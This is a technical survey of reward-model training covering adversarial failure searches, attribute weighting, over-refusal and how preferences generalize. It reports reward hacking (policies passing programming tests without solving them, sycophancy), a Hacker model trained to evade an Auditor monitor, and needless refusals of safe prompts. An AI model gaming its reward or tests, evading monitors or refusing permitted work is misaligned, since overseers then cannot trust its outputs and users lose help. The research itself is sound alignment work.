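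The attribute method found at least one flip on each side for 69% of harmlessness comparisons and 80% of helpfulness comparisons. When GPT-4o made random changes instead, these figures were 22% and 21%. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer responses, the attribute method found flips on both sides for only 33% of comparisons.

A reward model should change its preference if a rewrite makes the better answer false, so a flip is not necessarily an error. Before these rewrites can be used as training pairs, someone has to decide which response is better. Jiang and colleagues suggest using human or model labels for this, but they did not test it. The most useful rewrites would be those that move the score in the wrong direction. For example, one reward model gave a refusal a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

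In Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison, the attribute method could find bad responses that the reward model overrated, but did poorly at finding good responses that the model underrated. They attribute this to the method making its rewrites without using the reward model's scores. The method's original instructions may also contribute, since they deliberately make the preferred response worse, whereas REFORM needs a variant that is still good. A clear advantage of the attribute method is that it names the attribute changed in each rewrite. REFORM supplies only the failures, and describing what they have in common takes a separate analysis.

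### Using a second reward model to find failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search without a named attribute or a policy that already behaves well. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary, a language model that writes responses on which two reward models disagree. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other, the adversary's reward is

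R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the average score for ordinary responses to the prompt

Otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward. λ is between 8 and 12, so the adversary gains most from responses to which the second model gives very low scores. A filter then keeps responses on which the disagreement is unusually large. In each new pair, the adversary's response is rejected and an ordinary response with an above-average score is chosen.

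The second reward model is important. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against only one reward model for three times the optimal number of steps, fewer than 10% of its responses counted as successful attacks. Most of the responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the adversary's response was worse than the one it outscored. The human figures come from 50 samples per model.

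| Reward model attacked | Example of what it overrated | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish within a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

If the human judgments are right, labelling every adversarial response "rejected" would be wrong or unjustified for up to a fifth of pairs. The 24% in the second row also shows how unreliable a language model can be at judging such text.

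For training, Bukharin and colleagues attacked smaller reward models of their own. They added about 1,000 pairs per round and retrained from scratch each time. Two rounds worked best, and after that the attack stopped succeeding. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policy worse, probably because the adversary's responses are so similar. Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The process took about three times as much computing as standard training.

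Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models share, and a preference for overconfidence is probably one of them. Suppose λ, the weight on the second model's score, is 10. If both models give an overconfident answer a score of 1, the adversary's reward is 1 − 10 × 1 = −9. If an unpunctuated answer scores 1 with the first model and −1 with the second, the reward is 1 − 10 × (−1) = 11. The adversary will learn to drop punctuation, and the retrained model will favour overconfident answers as much as before. A designer could direct the search towards failures of candour by using a principle-conditioned reward model as the second model and giving it the candour principle.

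### What happens to the policy

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on failures that matter more than punctuation, including sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, and gaming, where a model passes programming tests without solving the problem. They also trained their own adversary, the Hacker, and a classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal representations to classify whether a high-scoring response is genuinely good, and the Hacker learns to get high rewards without being detected by the Auditor.

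In one approach, they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses. In the other, they left the reward model unchanged and multiplied each reward by a factor that falls towards zero when the Auditor detects likely exploitation. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Gaming rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
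| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Both kinds of retraining reduced sycophancy and gaming, but neither came close to undoing the damage from reinforcement learning. Both also made the policy less helpful than the ordinary reward model did. The KL penalty alone achieved more than half of the improvement. Beigi and colleagues blame Adv-RM's remaining failures on biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. Their own search did somewhat better, which fits this explanation.

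The Auditor's results are much stronger, though they come from the method's developers. The multiplication shrinks a suspicious response's score towards zero, but Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and shrinking a negative score raises it. Adding a constant to every score would also change the Auditor's effect, even though it leaves every preference probability the same.

### Who searches and who labels

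People are best at finding failures that depend on meaning, but they are slow and miss some. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and that the workers often preferred responses with broken links. Someone labelling candour pairs needs to have read the trials. Automated searches can test far more responses, including strange ones no person would think of, but much of what they test may be gibberish.

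The method that finds the reward model's errors can be separate from the one that labels the pairs. For mathematical reasoning, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct steps so subtly that the reward model accepts them, but labels each step by whether it is actually valid. A designer could do something similar for candour by taking a careful summary of the trials and having a model overstate one conclusion. The original summary then gives a standard for labelling the pair that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

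When labels come from how a response was made, someone should check the apparent failures the search finds, because wrong labels will be overrepresented among them, as with Crome's filter.

### When to stop

A search that no longer finds failures, which is the point at which Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, may only be too weak. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made small edits to rejected responses until they outscored the chosen ones, allowing up to 512 steps. After training against several kinds of attack, a reward model still failed 97% of the time when the search swapped in plausible words, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary reward model. Training raised the average number of edits needed for a successful attack from 49 to 83, but a designer who stopped each search after 40 edits would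 have thought both models much more robust than they were.

If 300 independent searches find no failures, the designer can be about 95% confident that this kind of search finds one less than 1% of the time. A stronger or different search might find them more often.

The policy should also be evaluated, since the reward model's accuracy can be misleading. Tamber and colleagues found that their most strongly trained reward model had a higher loss on ordinary pairs than the untreated one, yet it produced policies that an AI judge preferred. The policy should be checked throughout training, because a check only at the end can make an improved reward model look worse. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with an improved reward model reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the unimproved version was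 at 542.

To detect this kind of decline, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used in training giving the higher score. This check has the same limitation as Adv-RM, because an error in both halves of the data will not make the scores diverge.

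### Keeping a test set of unseen failures

Splitting the discovered failures at random into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because failures from one search resemble each other. A reward model that had learned only to penalize missing punctuation would do well on both sets. A better test uses failures from a separate search that was kept out of training and used different prompts and a different searcher. For example, Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against simple edits to characters and words, which reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93% to 67%. The success rate of attacks that used the model's own gradients to choose replacement words fell less, from 95% to 88%.

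A test set of failures also makes almost any new model look like an improvement, because it contains only pairs that the original reward model gets wrong. To correct for this, the designer can train a control model without the new pairs, using a different random seed, and compare it with the model trained on them. If the model trained on the new pairs ranks 80% of the test set correctly and the control ranks 30% correctly, the pairs account for 50 points of the improvement and retraining alone accounts for the other 30.

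If the attribute is candour, doctors could write the test questions while a language model searches for failures to train on. Some of the questions should have settled answers, so that the test also detects a reward model that has learned to reward doubt everywhere. The designer should then search the retrained model for failures again, because it may make different mistakes from the old one.

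## Setting how much the attribute counts against others

A minimal pair labelled in favour of candour teaches a reward model that more candour is better. It doesn't teach the model how much accuracy or usefulness is worth giving up for more candour, because the two responses are equal in everything else. Training still gives candour a weight, and that weight determines which response scores higher when candour conflicts with another attribute.

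### How agreement turns into a weight

In the linear example, suppose each minimal pair differs by one unit of candour, and a share q of the labels favour the candid response. The calculation that gave the accuracy weight applies again, with q in place of 0.88, so the candour weight settles at

w = ln(q / (1 − q))

The accuracy weight in the example is 2.0. The table shows what happens when an inaccurate, candid answer competes with an accurate, overconfident one.

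| Labels favouring candour | Candour weight | Probability that the inaccurate, candid answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.72 |
| 100% | unbounded | approaches 1 |

At 75%, accuracy wins. At 95%, candour overrides it, although no labeller ever compared the two.

A high share of labellers may agree only because the better response is easy to spot. If 97% of them prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, correct spelling gets a weight of 3.48 and outweighs accuracy, even though the labellers never said that a spelling mistake was worse than misreporting the trials.

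### When every label agrees

Labelling pairs by construction sets q to 1, so no finite weight minimizes the loss. The final weight then depends on settings unrelated to anyone's view of candour.

The amount of training is one factor in how much the attribute counts. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the candour weight reaches about 2.2 after 100 pairs, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. It passes the accuracy weight after about 84 pairs. Going through the same 100 pairs ten times has the same effect as using 1,000 new ones.

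Regularization, a penalty on large weights, keeps the result finite. Adding (λ/2)w² to the average loss, where w is the candour weight, stops w at 1.6 when λ is 0.1 and at 3.4 when λ is 0.01. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* uses a KL term that also rules out infinite gaps. In both cases, someone has to choose the penalty's strength, usually by looking at overall accuracy.

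Mistakes in making the pairs also affect the weight. If 10% of the rewrites fail and get the wrong label, the weight settles at 2.20. If a stricter audit reduces the failures to 1%, it settles at 4.60, so checking the data better more than doubles the weight on candour.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that near-certain labels also make the trade-off unstable under the Bradley–Terry model. To apply the probabilities from one of its examples, suppose the candid version wins 99% of candour pairs and the accurate version wins 98% of accuracy pairs. The inaccurate, candid answer then beats the accurate, overconfident one with probability 0.67. This probability falls to 0.50 if the candid version wins 98% of candour pairs and rises to 0.95 if it wins 99.9%, and few datasets are clean enough to distinguish these win rates.

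### Pairs in which two attributes conflict

To choose how much the target attribute counts against others, the designer needs conflict pairs, in which one response is better in that attribute and the other is better in something else. A person or a stated rule then determines which response is preferred.

Suppose a user asks whether the supplement will prevent her migraines. The candid answer explains how little the trials settle and stops there. The overconfident answer promises that the supplement works, then adds correct practical details, such as the dose in the trials, how long to try it and which side effects to watch for. The designer writes versions with one to four such details and asks doctors which answer would serve the user better. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

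| Practical details in the overconfident answer | Doctors who choose the candid answer | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −1 |

Each detail lowers the log-odds by 1, so a detail has a weight of 1. With no details the log-odds would be 3, which is the weight on candour. One unit of candour is therefore worth three practical details.

Careless labelling doesn't change this exchange rate. If the doctors were less consistent and the shares were 73%, 62%, 50% and 38%, both weights would halve, but candour would still be worth three details. The labels can also come from a fixed rule, such as "prefer the candid answer unless the other has more than three extra details". Every label is then consistent and both weights grow without limit, but their ratio ends up between three and four.

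Each added detail also makes the overconfident answer longer, so the designer should pad some of the candid answers. Otherwise, part of the weight that the reward model appears to give to details will actually be weight on length.

Conflicts like this occur naturally on only some prompts. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. The output aimed at helpfulness speculates about Ronaldo's future, while the one aimed at honesty keeps to the source text. On a question about scanning files for credit card numbers, the honest output is also more useful, because it avoids a factual mistake and a security risk in the output aimed at helpfulness. A pair like this can't teach a reward model how much honesty should count against helpfulness.

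Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often the more helpful of two responses was worse in another attribute. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, this happened in 3% of pairs for correctness and 77% for concision. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, it happened in 18% of pairs for honesty. A designer can use such separate ratings to find pairs where honesty and helpfulness conflict, but someone still has to decide which response should be preferred.

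Sometimes neither response should win. In the example, an answer that gives the practical details and admits the uncertainty is better than both, so the designer should include it and rank it first. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) provides some evidence from safety research that this helps. It compares training a model to refuse risky requests with training it to help as far as it safely can. The second approach scored slightly higher on safety (0.90 against 0.87) and won far more comparisons on helpfulness (0.53 against 0.30).

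### Letting a written rule decide

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) ranks five verdicts in a fixed order: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Llama 3.3 70B records facts about the prompt and each response, such as whether the user wants a step-by-step procedure and whether the response refuses. Eight handwritten rules turn these facts into verdicts. For example, if the user asks for a procedure on a sensitive topic, the rules count a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a fact, a rule or the ranking.

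Both responses in a pair are judged under the same reading of the prompt, and no single reading can make a refusal justified and an answer helpful. The rules about the prompt therefore determine whether helping or refusing is better, and ranking helpful compliance above justified refusal never decides a pair.

Lyu and Rahmani compared their rule-based labels with those from the same Llama model acting as an ordinary judge. The two sets of labels differed on 93 of 443 pairs. After DPO training on the rule-based labels, a policy refused 40.5% of safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% after training on the judge's labels. Refusals of toxic prompts hardly differed, at 85.0% and 84.8%. Changing about a fifth of the labels can therefore change how often a policy refuses safe prompts without a detectable change in refusals of toxic ones. The experiment doesn't show that rules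 are better in general, because the rule-based method had selected the pairs.

The recorded facts are a weak point because some are wrong. Judged against the answers of a six-person panel, Llama wrongly marked 43 of 182 prompts as asking for a procedure, though it never missed one that did. On sensitive topics, such mistakes can make needless refusals count as justified.

OpenAI fitted the weights to rankings set by rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A language model then estimates how likely it is that a response has each of about 20 features, such as an apology or judgmental language, and they add a weighted sum of these estimates to the helpfulness score. They generate several responses to each prompt and rank them by rule. For a request that the policy should refuse, a polite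 refusal comes first, judgmental or illogical refusals come next, and the forbidden content comes last. They then fit the weights so that the total reward gives the same order. If the helpfulness model scores the forbidden content above the polite refusal, the safety weights have to be large enough to reverse that order.

The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer safe prompts. A policy trained with human safety labels scored 91.7, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. The human-label policy scored lowest because its increase in needless refusals outweighed its gain in safety.

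### Soft labels, margins and explicit weights

A designer who already knows the right weight can set it with a soft label, which gives P a target t below 1, just as tie pairs give it a target of 0.5. The weight then settles at ln(t/(1 − t)), however many pairs the designer adds. For example, a target of 0.73 gives candour a weight of 1.0, half that of accuracy.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set the target to σ(γm), where m is the difference between two quality ratings and γ is a constant. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way on UltraFeedback scored 75.6% on RewardBench, against 73.0% with ordinary DPO, though its safety score fell from 73.7% to 71.1%. On noisier data from Reddit votes, the gain in conversation quality was larger, from 6.49 to 7.23 out of 10. Soft labels seem to limit overfitting, but the researchers chose γ by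 validation accuracy, so its value doesn't reflect a judgment about how much any attribute should count.

Adding a fixed margin inside the loss, as in −log σ(d − m), is less useful here because it pushes the two scores further apart and sets no upper limit on the gap when all the labels agree.

Another option is to keep the attributes separate and combine them with an explicit weight. Tsoi and Dönmez study a version of DPO that uses preference pairs for helpfulness, adjusts for a second attribute with a separate reward model, and balances the two with an adjustable weight. For helpfulness against concision, changing the weight produced a clean trade-off. With honesty as the second attribute, every trained policy scored lower on honesty than the starting model, whatever the weight, so the policy's behavior still needs checking. Long, repetitive outputs explain part of the drop, because scores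 rose when the researchers suppressed repetition.

### Training against five biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when every label counts against an attribute. They studied five attributes that reward models may overvalue: length, structure (such as bullet lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each attribute, the researchers made test pairs from answers to 100 questions, using GPT-4o to do RATE's double rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves, because the questions were about language-processing research. They call the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the majority its miscalibration.

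Four reward models trained on the same public dataset had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Structure needed little correction, because the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They would therefore be poor judges of conflict pairs that involve flattery.

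To make training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add the attribute to the rejected response. The original chosen response stayed "chosen". They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per attribute, added some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon attributes, and fine-tuned the reward models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

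| Attribute | How often the models chose the version with it | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Neither rise is statistically significant, but both are in the direction we would expect from the labels.

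### Why the training overcorrected

In every new pair, the response with the added attribute is labeled as worse, so q is 0 and the weight keeps falling as long as training continues. This helped with jargon, which the models overvalued. But the models already chose the sycophantic version less often than people did, and lowering the weight moved them further from people's choices. The labels for structure contradicted the people in the study, who preferred the structured version about nine times in ten.

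The human votes could have supplied soft labels. A target of 0.209 for the version with more jargon gives a weight of −1.33, and a target of 0.337 for the longer version gives −0.68. Sycophancy would need something close to tie pairs, and structure could have been left alone. Matching the overall share of human votes isn't enough, though. If people choose the sycophantic version half the time for good reasons, a model that chooses it half the time at random will still differ from them on half the pairs.

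The training pairs also differ in more than jargon. Each pair compares a rewrite of the originally rejected response with a different response that was already better, whereas a minimal pair would compare the rewrite with its own original. Only the rejected side has been through GPT-4o. If the chosen response is also more accurate, a reward model with an accuracy weight of 2.0 and a jargon weight of 0 starts with a 0.88 probability of preferring it. The first update to the jargon weight is then 0.12η, instead of the 0.5η from a minimal pair.

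In these pairs, the better response is always the one without jargon. The set also needs pairs where the chosen response has jargon added but still ranks above a plain rejected one. Such pairs stop the penalty on jargon from outgrowing the weight on quality. If they are as numerous as the pairs with jargon in the rejected response, and the difference in quality is the same in every pair, the jargon weight settles at zero.

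Overcorrection can also do practical harm. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests whether models that get a question wrong accept valid corrections from users. Models trained only to distrust users tended to reject true information. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about the user's claim, accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections.

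### Using edits to reduce the weight of suspect pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much each training pair counts instead of setting a penalty for each attribute. It edits the chosen response to remove superficial features, such as bullet points, repetition or confident phrasing, and uses the edited response, which gets no label of its own, to test the reward model during training. If the edit changes the gap between the chosen and rejected scores a lot, the model was probably relying on those features, and the original pair counts for less in the loss.

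The weight of a pair is 1 minus the average change in the gap, with an extra deduction if the edited response scores below the rejected one. The minimum weight is 0.1. If removing the bullet points reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.9, the change is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4. DynaCF recalculates these weights throughout training.

The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore style, and its hard pairs are those where style favours the worse response.

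| Test | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest where style is misleading and shrink with the larger model. The method needs about 12% more compute. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the RM-Bench score to 66.4%, below the score from ordinary training.

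Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited responses as additional chosen ones. This lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 74.9% to 73.8% at the stronger of two settings. The result is a reason not to add edited pairs automatically, but it doesn't apply to contrastive pairs in general. The edits followed simple rules, and each edited response was paired with the old rejected one, so the two responses differed in more than the edited attribute.

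DynaCF can reduce a reward model's reliance on an attribute, but it can't teach the model an attribute that is missing from the data. It also treats confident wording as superficial, so a designer who wants to teach candour would have to remove the edit for confident wording. The method also depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores double during training, the changes in the gaps double too, and more pairs lose their influence even though the model's rankings are the same.

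### The share of contrastive pairs in the mix

In the linear example, ordinary pairs don't reduce the candour weight, because candour never differs in them. In real data it sometimes does. Suppose an ordinary dataset contains 1,000 pairs that differ only in candour, and 40% of the labels favour the candid response. Adding 1,000 contrastive pairs that all favour the candid response raises the combined share to 70% and the weight to 0.85. Adding 9,000 raises them to 94% and 2.75. The size of the contrastive set therefore affects how much candour counts against other attributes, even if the designer chose that size for convenience.

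Over-refusal is the best-studied result of giving an attribute the wrong weight. A dataset that only contrasts refusals with harmful answers never penalizes refusing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reward-model data in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one on harmful prompts, and a normal answer is preferred to a refusal on safe prompts. A model was instructed to write those refusals. *Command A* (2025) reports that keeping the two kinds of data separate was crucial because it let the developers weight them differently.

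There is no reliable ratio to copy. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good responses without seeing rejected ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on about 5% refusals was often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) uses about 10% safety data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varies the share of general data used to train a small Portuguese-language model while keeping the safety examples fixed. The model wrongly refused 9.2% of safe prompts when general data made up 10% of the mix, 5.4% at 30%, 21.2% at 50% and 9.2% at 60%. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each share had only one training run, but wrongful refusals didn't fall steadily as the share of general data rose.

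The content of the added data may matter more than the amount. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the harmless phrases a model has learned to associate with refusal and builds safe requests around them. Just 248 such examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones. For candour, the equivalent would be questions about supplements where the evidence is strong and the right answer is firm.

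A designer can choose the share of contrastive pairs by training several reward models with different shares and testing them on some of the doctors' conflict pairs from the migraine example, held out of training. The designer then keeps the model whose choices change where the doctors' do, at about three practical details.

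## How far the lesson generalizes

A reward model that switches sides at about three practical details has learned the doctors' trade-off on questions about a migraine supplement. The designer also wants it to reward candour in conversations that nobody wrote pairs for. Those conversations can differ from the training pairs in at least five ways, and success with one is weak evidence about the others:

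- The prompts are new. The model learned about candour from questions on supplements and now scores answers about pension funds.
- The attribute is stronger. A response is more candid than any response in the training pairs.
- The attribute takes a new form. The training pairs expressed doubt with words like "may", and a response now expresses it by describing what the trials failed to measure.
- A different attribute matters, such as flattery, which none of the contrastive pairs involved. This is a held-out attribute.
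- The responses come from a policy that has been through many rounds of training to raise its score.

### New prompts

Most experiments take their test prompts from the same dataset as their training prompts, which is a mild test. A harder test changes the prompts in a way that bears directly on the attribute. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on attitudes to risk in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained models to prefer a likely, modest payoff to an unlikely, enormous one. They hope that an AI system with bad goals but a strong dislike of risk would cooperate with people for a small reward instead of attempting a rebellion. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the preference must hold at far larger stakes than those in training.

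Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2% of situations with astronomical stakes. DPO on low-stakes situations raised this to 52%, and fine-tuning on worked answers, with no rejected responses, raised it to about 70%. A reward model ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning 99.6% of the time. But picking the better of two finished answers is easier than writing one, so this result doesn't show that the reward model generalized better than the policies.

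*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* repeated the DPO recipe on four newer models, with less success. In each of its 600 low-stakes pairs, the reasoning in the chosen response leads to the option that suits an agent with the intended degree of risk aversion, while the reasoning in the rejected response leads to the option with the highest average payoff. The table gives the percentage of test situations in which each model picked the intended option.

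| Model | Medium stakes, before | Medium stakes, after DPO | Astronomical stakes, before | Astronomical stakes, after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.5 | 45.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.0 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Only Qwen3.8-27B changed much. The other three barely changed even at medium stakes, so they may never have learned the preference, in which case there was nothing to generalize. Results on new low-stakes gambles would show whether they had learned it.

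Qwen3.8-27B also seems to have become too cautious. On a separate set of gambles where excessive caution leads to the wrong choice, its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 57.5%. None of the rejected responses in its training pairs came from an overcautious agent, so the pairs did not discourage more caution than intended.

The paper's main method trains the student model on its own answers to 960 open-ended prompts about uncertain decisions, without preference pairs. A copy of the student, with a risk-averse constitution in its system prompt, assigns a probability to every token of those answers, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. With the best of 12 constitutions, the average share of intended choices across three levels of stakes rose from 14% to 91% for Gemma-4-31B and from 10% to 86% for Gemma-4-12B. For Qwen3.8-27B it reached 39%, slightly below the 43% from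 DPO. These results show that a trained preference can generalize across stakes, but they aren't evidence that contrastive pairs produce such a preference.

The same students also faced gambles over other resources. Gemma-4-31B picked the risk-averse option in 81% of gambles over its own computing time, up from 23%. For gambles over a user's money, the share rose only from 21% to 26%. That is arguably a success, because under the constitution the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow users' preferences about theirs. With Gemma-4-12B, the share for users' money rose from 23% to 57%, so the caution spread further than it should have. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which prompts the lesson should affect. For example, a lesson about candour on evidence should change answers about pension funds but not bedtime stories.

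### Stronger degrees than the pairs show

Designers may want a policy to become more candid than any response they have to train it on. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that preference pairs can achieve this. They hypothesize that in some natural pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, so fine-tuning on it alone doesn't help. Under their hypothesis, training the model to prefer that response to a worse one would still make the model better than either response.

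They tested this with an attribute that a program can count, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per response on average. They then trained it in several ways and counted the headings in its responses to unseen prompts.

| Training | Headings in the chosen response | Headings in the rejected response | Average afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
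| Fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average towards three. Preferring three headings to two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows show that the direction of the difference was responsible, since reversing the labels nearly eliminated headings and equal numbers had almost no effect. (Fine-tuning on nine headings also overshot, so pairs aren't the only cause of excess.)

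The linear example explains why DPO increased the number of headings so much. If each heading adds w to the score, preferring three to two makes w positive, and nothing in the pair limits the reward for a sixth heading or a sixtieth. The policy can then amplify a preference that looks mild. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Multiplying each response's probability by e^(score/β) then multiplies the average count by e^(w/β). Raising the average from 5.9 to 81.1 requires w/β to be about 2.6, so when β is 0.1, w only has to be 0.26. A reward model with that weight would prefer three headings to two with a probability of less than 0.6.

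Pairs of moderately candid answers could therefore teach a policy to be very candid, which is useful if nobody has written excellent examples. They could also teach it to doubt everything. The graded rewrites of the migraine answer offer some protection against this, because the version with needless doubt loses to the version with slightly less doubt. A neural network can represent that reversal, though a single linear weight can't.

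The gains were far smaller when Geng and colleagues moved from headings to general quality. They paired Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from a 3B Llama model, and trained the 8B model to prefer its own. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and it improved on seven of them. Fine-tuning it on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. In a similar test on UltraFeedback, they removed every response from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 8B model's average to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

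Training can push a model to add any number of headings, but that push alone can't make it solve harder mathematics problems. Candour is probably somewhere in between, because a model can add caveats as easily as headings but has to understand the trials to know which caveats are true.

Even so, small differences between weak responses can be useful at scale. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's, and it matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much larger models to write and grade its pairs. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, showing that even if two teachers are each misleading alone, the difference between their labels points in the right direction as long as one is better than the other, and a student that is already strong will probably improve by training on it.

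### The labelled attribute may not be the one that teaches

The heading experiment is easy to interpret because the researchers controlled the one attribute they measured. In most datasets, the two responses in a pair differ in many ways, and a policy can improve for reasons unrelated to the label. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such improvements can be.

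They had Nemotron-4B answer 3,500 mathematics problems and built four sets of preference pairs from the answers: a correct answer preferred to an incorrect one, an incorrect answer preferred to a correct one, two correct answers, and two incorrect answers. They then trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on each set. Every set raised its mathematics score from about 71.1%, even the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs of incorrect answers gave the worst, 71.9%.

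If the labels had taught the model about correctness, the reversed set should have made it worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. That would explain why pairs with equally correct answers help. It explains the reversed pairs less convincingly, because their labels favour wrong answers, which presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from an effect of DPO that depends little on which response is labelled better. The differences are also small, and noise could account for part of the 1.1 points between the best and worst sets.

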